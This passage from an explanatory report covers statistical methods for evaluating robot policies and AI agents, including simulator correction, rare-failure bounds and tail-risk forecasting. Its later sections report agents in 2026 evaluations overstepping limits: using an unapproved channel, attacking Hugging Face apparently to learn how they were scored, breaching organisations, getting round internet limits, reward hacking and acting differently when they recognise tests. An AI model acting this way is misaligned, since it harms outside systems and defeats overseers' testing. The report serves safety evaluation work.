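Here r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that she sets before seeing either. If the new policy is no better, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore check after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as her capital reaches 20. With a constant stake of one half, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, provided that the old one never succeeds alone. The actual method adjusts the stake as results come in.

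On data from more than 4,500 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than stopping rules that use only success and failure. However, partial scores can favor a different policy than success rates do. Suppose one policy always completes 80% of the steps but never finishes the task, while another finishes 60% of the time and completes no steps the rest of the time. The first has the higher average score, but most users would probably prefer the second.

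Stopping early also leaves a poor estimate of how good the winner is. Nineteen trials may be enough to show that one towel-folding policy beats another, but the winner's true success rate could still lie anywhere in a wide range. Because the test stops when the lead is large, the observed gap between the policies tends to be larger than the true one.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Another approach is to get more information out of each real trial. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim, which combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The tester simulates the policy in a large number of scenes, picks some of them at random, and runs the real robot in those as well. If n scenes have both kinds of trial and N have only a simulated one, the estimate of the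 real average score is

(average simulated score over all n + N scenes) + (1/n) Σ (real score − simulated score)

where the sum covers the n paired scenes. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second corrects the bias.

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 74% of 1,000 scenes. In the 50 scenes that the tester also runs on the real robot, the simulated robot succeeds 40 times and the real one 33 times. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 14 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 60%. The real trials alone would have given 66%, which is too high because the 50 scenes were easier than average: the simulated robot succeeded in 80% of them, compared with 74% overall.

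This works only if the simulated scores reflect which scenes are hard for the real robot. The correlation ρ between simulated and real scores measures how well they do, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In the ideal case, the tester simulates an unlimited number of scenes, knows ρ, and scales the simulated scores to minimize the variance of her estimate. This multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n real trials give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.7, 50 trials give the precision of 50/0.51, or about 98.

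SureSim doesn't scale the simulated scores. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, its variance falls by a factor of 2(1 − ρ) at best, and a useless simulator makes the estimate worse:

| Correlation between real and simulated scores | Worth of 50 real trials, best scaling | Worth of 50 real trials, no scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 263 | 250 |

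Badithela and colleagues tested the method with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and 3D models that software generated from a photograph of each. Their first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. They tested 60 objects both on the real arm and in simulation, and another 700 in simulation only. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real trials alone would have needed about 80 objects to match this, so the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. The reduction was smaller than in the ideal case, probably because a guaranteed interval has to allow for larger corrections than any that occurred. The 60 objects still required 300 runs of the arm, because the researchers tried each object in five positions.

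A second policy, π0, had trained on a wide range of tasks before the researchers adapted it to this one. They tested it with objects in four starting positions, found a correlation of 0.59 and saved over 20% of the trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about zero and the savings disappeared. Much of the 0.59 therefore seems to have come from one position being harder than the others in both simulation and reality. A tester can't know how many trials she will save until she has run some paired trials.

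To get even these correlations, the researchers gave the real and simulated policies the same random seed and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulations with slightly different object positions. A robot can succeed on one trial and fail on the next from what looks like the same starting position, so no simulator could predict every trial.

### Video simulators

Building a physics simulation of a new scene takes a long time. A world model, the kind of learned simulator Waymo uses for driving, can instead start from a photograph and generate video of what the arm's actions would do. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

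In 2026 tests, these simulators often ranked policies much as real trials did. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies over the same 90 sessions and reports a correlation of 0.983 between their success rates in generated and real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduces the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a network of evaluators who compare policies on real robots of the same type. The evaluation took only 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

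The two tests measure different things. In the first, the simulator received a list of the actions each policy took, so the policy never had to react to generated images. In RoboWorld, the policy chooses each action from the latest generated image, as it would have to if the simulator replaced real trials. Small errors in the images can then change the policy's actions, which makes this test harder and more relevant.

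As in Xiaomi's driving test, having only six policies leaves some uncertainty, so the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.983 runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. Policies that differ widely are also easy to rank, but developers mostly need to compare a policy with a slightly changed version of it. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses policies with a wide range of success rates and finds a correlation of 0.88. It compares the simulator with 20 real trials per policy, so the standard error of a real success rate can be as high as 11 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't have matched the real results exactly. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses five real trials per task and policy.

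World models tend to overestimate how often the robot succeeds. In that last comparison, both world models made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) gives one cause. When the gripper misses an object, a world model may generate a successful grasp anyway. The paper uses a physics simulator in place of real trials. According to the line it fits to earlier world models' results, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in the simulator would appear to succeed about 18% of the time in a world model. The paper's own world model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

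Technical settings can also change the ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests several world models using only two computing steps to generate the video. With that setting, some rank Octo above OpenVLA, which had done better on real robots, while others keep the correct order. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, considers such simulators valuable for ranking policies even when their success rates don't match the real ones. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that moves in new ways or exploits an error in the simulator.

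These correlations can't go into the formula from the previous section, because they compare average success rates across policies rather than the outcomes of individual trials. A simulator could give every policy the right success rate but choose at random which scenes the policy fails in. Its results would then correlate perfectly with real results across policies but not at all within any one policy, so pairing its runs with real trials wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

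### When a simulator picks the winner

A developer whose simulator has ranked past policies correctly may want to let it approve the next one without real trials. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, examine this problem for searches in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where a model predicts the results of experiments that are expensive to run. Their mathematics also applies to a simulator that stands in for a real robot.

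A model whose predictions are almost perfect on average can still lead a developer to choose the worst candidate, because picking the highest predicted score favours candidates the model overrates, as happened with the sepsis treatments. Suppose a developer simulates 50 equally good policies, and the simulated success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest simulated rate will, on average, look about 11 points better than it is. This exaggeration grows as she simulates more policies.

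Ma and Zhao propose using predictions to choose what to try next, but basing every conclusion on real measurements. A bad simulator can then waste trials, but it can't cause false approvals more often than the chosen error rate allows. A laboratory loses this protection if it counts simulated successes as real ones. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which such a procedure always certifies the wrong candidate without running any real experiments. SureSim avoids this problem by using real trials to correct the simulated scores and widening its interval when the two disagree. Ma and Zhao explicitly allow calibrated predictions of this kind.

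A developer could also audit her simulator before trusting it. Testing randomly chosen policies is a poor audit. If the simulator badly overrates 1% of policies, a search through 50 will include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and that policy may well get the highest score. A better audit is to repeat the search many times, drawing 50 policies in each round and testing only the simulator's top scorer on the real robot. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of these winners are badly overrated, she would need 59 rounds without a bad one. If measuring each winner's success rate takes 50 trials, that is 2,950 real trials, more than the Toyota team ran in its whole study.

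Such an audit is worthwhile only if the developer runs a great many searches. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, it reduced the number of real evaluations by a factor of 25 when they shared the audit and training across many designs. But those experiments involved choosing settings and designs for neural networks, where one training run gives a fairly direct measurement. The audit also stops being valid when the developer retrains the simulator or starts considering different kinds of policy, both of which happen often in robotics. Ma and Zhao also prove that predictions can't reduce real testing at all for a buyer who has to choose the best from a short, fixed list of unrelated policies.

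### Dangerous failures

All these methods are meant to measure average performance, and a success rate is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. In the carrot task, a trial counted as a failure if the arm pushed the carrot off the counter, hit the back wall, knocked the plate into the sink or pressed too hard towards the table, just as it did if the arm never got the carrot onto the plate. A policy could raise its success rate from 68% to 76% by moving faster while hitting the wall twice as often.

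A laboratory could count collisions separately, but a few dozen trials would give it little information about rare ones. Fifty trials without a dangerous failure leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. At that rate, an arm that does 500 tasks a day would have 29 dangerous failures daily. Stopping early raises the bound. Eight trials are enough to settle the comparison in the spill task, but even if none has a dangerous failure, the bound is 31%.

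Comparing how often two policies fail is impractical when failures are rare, even with a stopping rule. If one policy fails dangerously once in 1,000 runs and another once in 2,000, an ordinary statistical test needs about 47,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a stopping rule cut that by 70%, each policy would still need about 14,000 runs, or nearly 1,200 hours of testing at five minutes a run.

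Simulated runs don't lower the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures unless the tester assumes something about the simulator. Suppose 60 paired trials contain no dangerous failure, real or simulated. The bound is 4.9%, the same as for 60 real trials alone. Simulating more scenes doesn't lower it, because the real robot could have a fault that the simulator never reproduces. Badithela and colleagues needed fewer real trials because ordinary performance in simulation was correlated with ordinary performance on the real robot, not because the simulator predicted accidents.

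Like learned driving simulators, video simulators for robots may leave out accidents that are rare in their training recordings. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which sets out how to build world models for testing robots, says these models should reproduce a policy's risks as well as its success rate. But its central measure is the correlation between real and simulated success rates, and that correlation would barely change if the simulator left out every dangerous collision.

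Developers can reduce the danger without measuring it precisely. Gao and colleagues discuss safety mechanisms including limits on the robot's actions, monitoring and human takeover. A limit on force is much easier to test than a learned policy, because a tester can press the arm against a force sensor as often as she likes instead of waiting for the policy to make a mistake. Such tests can show that a collision would be mild, but not how often one would happen.

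## AI agents with tools: expensive tests and tests that reach real systems

An engineer can cap the force of a robot arm and check the cap with a sensor, but it is much harder to limit what a program can do with a web browser, a command line and somebody's passwords. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools like these. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (called a scaffold) runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or uses up its budget. The policy is the combination of model, scaffold, instructions and tools, so changing any of them makes a new policy.

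A rollout can take hours or days because the tasks are long. An agent repairing a large program has to run it, read the errors and try again, and every step uses paid computing time. The agent's commands also take effect on any system the computer can reach. If the agent sends a message during a test, the message is real unless somebody has first built a harmless copy of the systems the agent uses.

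### What a long run costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has published an unusually complete set of prices for long runs. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

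The benchmark measures mathematical skill, but a safety test with equally long runs would cost about as much. At $300 a run, the 299 runs without a failure needed to establish a 1% limit on the failure rate would cost about $90,000. Establishing a limit of one failure in 10,000 would cost about $9 million for one version of one policy. If each run took 72 hours, 299 runs would take about two and a half years one after another, or three days on 299 copies in parallel.

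Even the price of a run can be hard to control. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so their software used those of a cheaper model. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Since 65 attempts did so, Astra's benchmark run probably cost about $37,000, rather than the figure of roughly $20,000 that they give. (They later discounted one solution that had cost more than $300 at the true prices.)

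Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it spent more than $220,000, and Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
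| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

If Astra's true chance of solving problem 548 is one in three, a single attempt will fail two times out of three. A single safety run would miss a dangerous action just as often if the agent took it in a third of its attempts. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so a developer who spent only $300 testing for a dangerous ability could wrongly conclude that the model lacked it. Spending more doesn't guarantee a solution either, since Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none.

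Such results also become outdated quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Astra's 3% was a fair score for one model on one budget, but two months later it was a poor guide to what AI could do.

### A shortage of long tasks

Testers need suitable tasks as well as money for more runs. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not the length of the agent's run.

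METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and staff have to check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task.

In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. One of the main researchers behind the time horizons had already complained in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

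Repeating the five long tasks would help little. METR notes that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed at another third. Six runs of one task therefore tend to have the same result, so thirty runs on five tasks amount to little more than five observations. If a model could do three of the five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would be about 15% to 95%.

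New tasks take a lot of skilled work. METR usually pays professionals to complete each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Timing fifty new 16-hour tasks once each would take them at least 800 hours, and longer if some of them failed. Safety testers face the same shortage of long tasks, because they need jobs that keep an agent busy for two days to learn whether it becomes careless or deceptive on the second.

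Succeeding half the time is also a low standard of reliability. METR doesn't report the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring this would take many more tasks, and faulty tasks could distort the result. If a set-up mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent appears to fail 1% of the time.

### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well a model can break into computer systems, the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

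The 1,200 agents were in contact, so one agent's behaviour could spread to the others. Statistically, the whole episode is closer to a single run, and a repeat might produce no attackers or 1,200. Treating it as 700 failures in 1,200 runs would make the interval around 58% too narrow.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that had been going on since April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Such mistakes are especially serious in a cyber evaluation because the tester asks the agent to attack something. Unlike a crash in a driving test, which is always a failure, a successful break-in is the result the tester is looking for, and only the choice of target makes it harmless.

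Stopping a test at the first failure limits the damage only if somebody notices the failure. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its own agents were probably responsible. A tester who watches an agent's score may not see what else the agent did, whereas anyone in a test car would notice a crash. Monitoring the connections that agents make, as well as their answers, would address this, but it takes more staff and money.

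The incidents also reduced the number of tests. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got round limits on its internet access, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites.

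A pause protects outsiders but stops the team from collecting evidence. A team that makes 100 runs a week loses 300 runs in a three-week pause, as many as a 1% claim requires. The developer also needs runs with tools to find out whether her new safeguards work. She can start with a weaker model, which is less likely to do serious harm, but it may not find a gap in the safeguards that a stronger model would.

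### Isolated tests and live ones

The safest place for an agent is a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside. In the Erdős benchmark, for example, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the agent only mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, with no network connection. They checked its proofs in a separate sealed environment so that the agent couldn't tamper with the checker. Isolation makes this test only slightly less realistic, because mathematicians can do most of their work without contacting anyone.

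An agent that manages a company's servers or books travel needs websites, accounts and other people to work with. A tester can imitate these, but an imitation company accepts only the actions its builder foresaw, so testing there won't show what happens when the agent finds a forgotten administrator account at a real one. The agent may also notice that the company has no history or that nobody answers its e-mails naturally, and conclude that it is being tested.

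Suppose an agent recognises 90% of isolated tests and behaves safely in those, but does something dangerous in 1% of all other runs. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would get through 300 runs without a dangerous action about 5% of the time. Because it can, only about 30 of the 300 runs show how it behaves in real use, and it passes 74% of the time. If the tester knew which 30 they were, she could calculate a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the rate of dangerous behaviour. She usually doesn't know, and she couldn't find out by doing more runs of the same kind. She can search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

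A live test uses real systems instead of imitations, although the agent may still recognise that the task is artificial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 122 runs with a live internet connection. Agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, or 8.2% (exact 95% confidence interval 4.0% to 14.6%). The percentage counts runs rather than actions because an agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do so again in the same run.

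The interval covers only chance variation among runs like these. The rate could change with a different model, a new scaffold, stricter instructions, wider permissions, or a task that gives the agent more reason to break a rule. The interval also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, whose requests the Institute didn't sample. If many of the runs shared a few tasks, the interval would be too narrow even for the Institute's own conditions. The share doesn't measure danger either, since an unsanctioned action can be trivial or serious. Even if no run had caused serious damage, the upper bound on the rate of serious damage would be 2.4% per run.

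Comparing live runs with isolated ones could show how misleading the isolated ones are, but it takes many runs of each. If agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of live runs and 4% of isolated ones, a tester would need about 550 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 44 of the live runs would include an unsanctioned action on a real system. At $300 a run, all 1,100 runs would cost $330,000.

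One compromise is to let the agent read live websites but not change anything on them, though even a request to read a page reaches somebody else's server. Another is to have a person approve every outgoing action, but this tests the agent and the person together, as happens when a driver supervises a test car. A third is the shadow mode that cooling engineers use, in which the agent proposes actions that nobody carries out. This works for the first action, but the second usually depends on the response to the first, which was never carried out.

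The 2026 incidents complicate the choice because tests that the companies believed were isolated actually reached real systems. An engineer can check parts of a sandbox without running an agent, for example by trying to open forbidden connections herself. This is cheap and worth doing, but she will try only the routes she can think of, and a cyber evaluation is meant to test whether an agent can find routes she missed.

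### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

If a severe failure is too rare to appear in a test, the tester can look for signs that some inputs came close to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to do this for queries to a language model. A model's answers vary between attempts, so even a query that it refuses a hundred times may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

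Counting harmful answers reduces each query to a pass or a failure. The elicitation probability is more informative, because it distinguishes a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if both got a safe answer. Jones and colleagues measure it for every query in a small test set and study how it rises among the riskiest ones. In a typical case it might rise like this:

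| How rare the query is | Its chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

These made-up numbers follow the pattern that the method assumes. The measured chances of a harmful answer are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when queries become ten times rarer. Continuing that pattern gives forecasts of 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵. A test with 1,000 queries and one answer to each would almost certainly find no harmful answers, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries from the same source would have about a 10% chance of producing one.

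To make the pattern a straight line, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for the riskiest queries

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast score rises with n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use, for example, to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three standard distributions, and the straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution.

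The same line gives the share of queries whose risk exceeds any chosen level. It also helps forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer at deployment, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a harmful answer. This can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

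### How good the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used another model to write 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 of these and used the results to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four Claude models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

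The average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk more often, in 72% of cases compared with 34%. An underestimate can lead a developer to release something dangerous.

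A second experiment was closer to the behaviour of agents. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14. But picking an answer on a questionnaire is very different from acting on it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

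They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas in practice users find new purposes for a model and attackers adapt to its defences. Because the line is fitted to ten points, a different sample of queries can give a noticeably different forecast.

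### A rare kind of query

Later work confirms that the choice of queries is the method's main weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, 250 prompts were used to predict the highest score among 2,050 others. The prediction was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it extrapolated only about eightfold.

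They name two conditions for the forecast to hold. The scores have to keep following the straight line far beyond the test, and the test has to contain the kinds of queries that will turn out to be riskiest. The second condition can fail even if the tester samples perfectly. If one query in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a random sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million queries will contain about 200. The driving tester has the same problem with low sun, and it can't be detected from the ten points on the line.

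Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its riskiest behaviour becomes easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world where an agent had to avoid rare traps. The method is promising for rare dangers that the developer has already collected examples of, but it seems less likely to help with kinds of input that are missing from the training set.

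Other results are more favourable. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that better measurements of each query's risk can accurately predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test. They also found that testing only one answer per request can greatly understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most predictable response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so measuring one wording of each request isn't enough.

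To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change with importance weights. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri blended a model with a less safe version of itself, measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated back to the original. On one small model, this needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to separate requests that sometimes succeed from those that never did in 100,000 attempts. That task is easier than estimating the exact rate.

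Researchers can also choose the queries for mathematical convenience. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers and steer the sampling towards those that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive output. They can estimate the probability of such output under these artificial prompts with as few as 200 evaluations, but they say this doesn't estimate how often the behaviour would happen in use. They also note that OpenAI's method, which aims to estimate real-world frequency by testing models on conversations like those in deployment, loses precision when events are rare enough.

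### From answers to actions

None of these savings carries over easily to agents that work for hours. Jones and colleagues reduce the number of different queries a tester needs, but the tester still has to measure the risk of each one. In most of their experiments this took little computation, because a language model can calculate the probability of a given sentence in one step. An agent's success at breaking into a server depends on hundreds of commands and on how the server responds, so the tester has to run the agent repeatedly. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times at $300 a run would cost $30 million. A hundred runs would also be too few to tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-100-million risk, and the forecast depends on such differences.

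The tester could instead score near misses, as the driving researchers did when they measured how close cars came to colliding. She might record how many safeguards an agent got past before it stopped. She would have to use real failures to find out whether such scores would rise in a straight line, and whether a run that gets past three safeguards is closer to disaster than one that gets past two.

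Making an agent less safe on purpose is riskier still, because an altered agent with tools may take harmful actions, while a chat model only gives the tester a harmful answer. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The tester could run the altered agent in a sandbox, but that agent is also the one most likely to try to escape.

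Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast after release, using the riskiest queries users have sent. This suits a staged deployment. A type of request that makes up one query in 5,000 would probably be missing from a test of 1,000, but would appear about 20 times in the first 100,000 real queries. The developer could then see the line bend upwards and stop the deployment before it reached a million queries, though some of those 20 requests might already have done serious harm.
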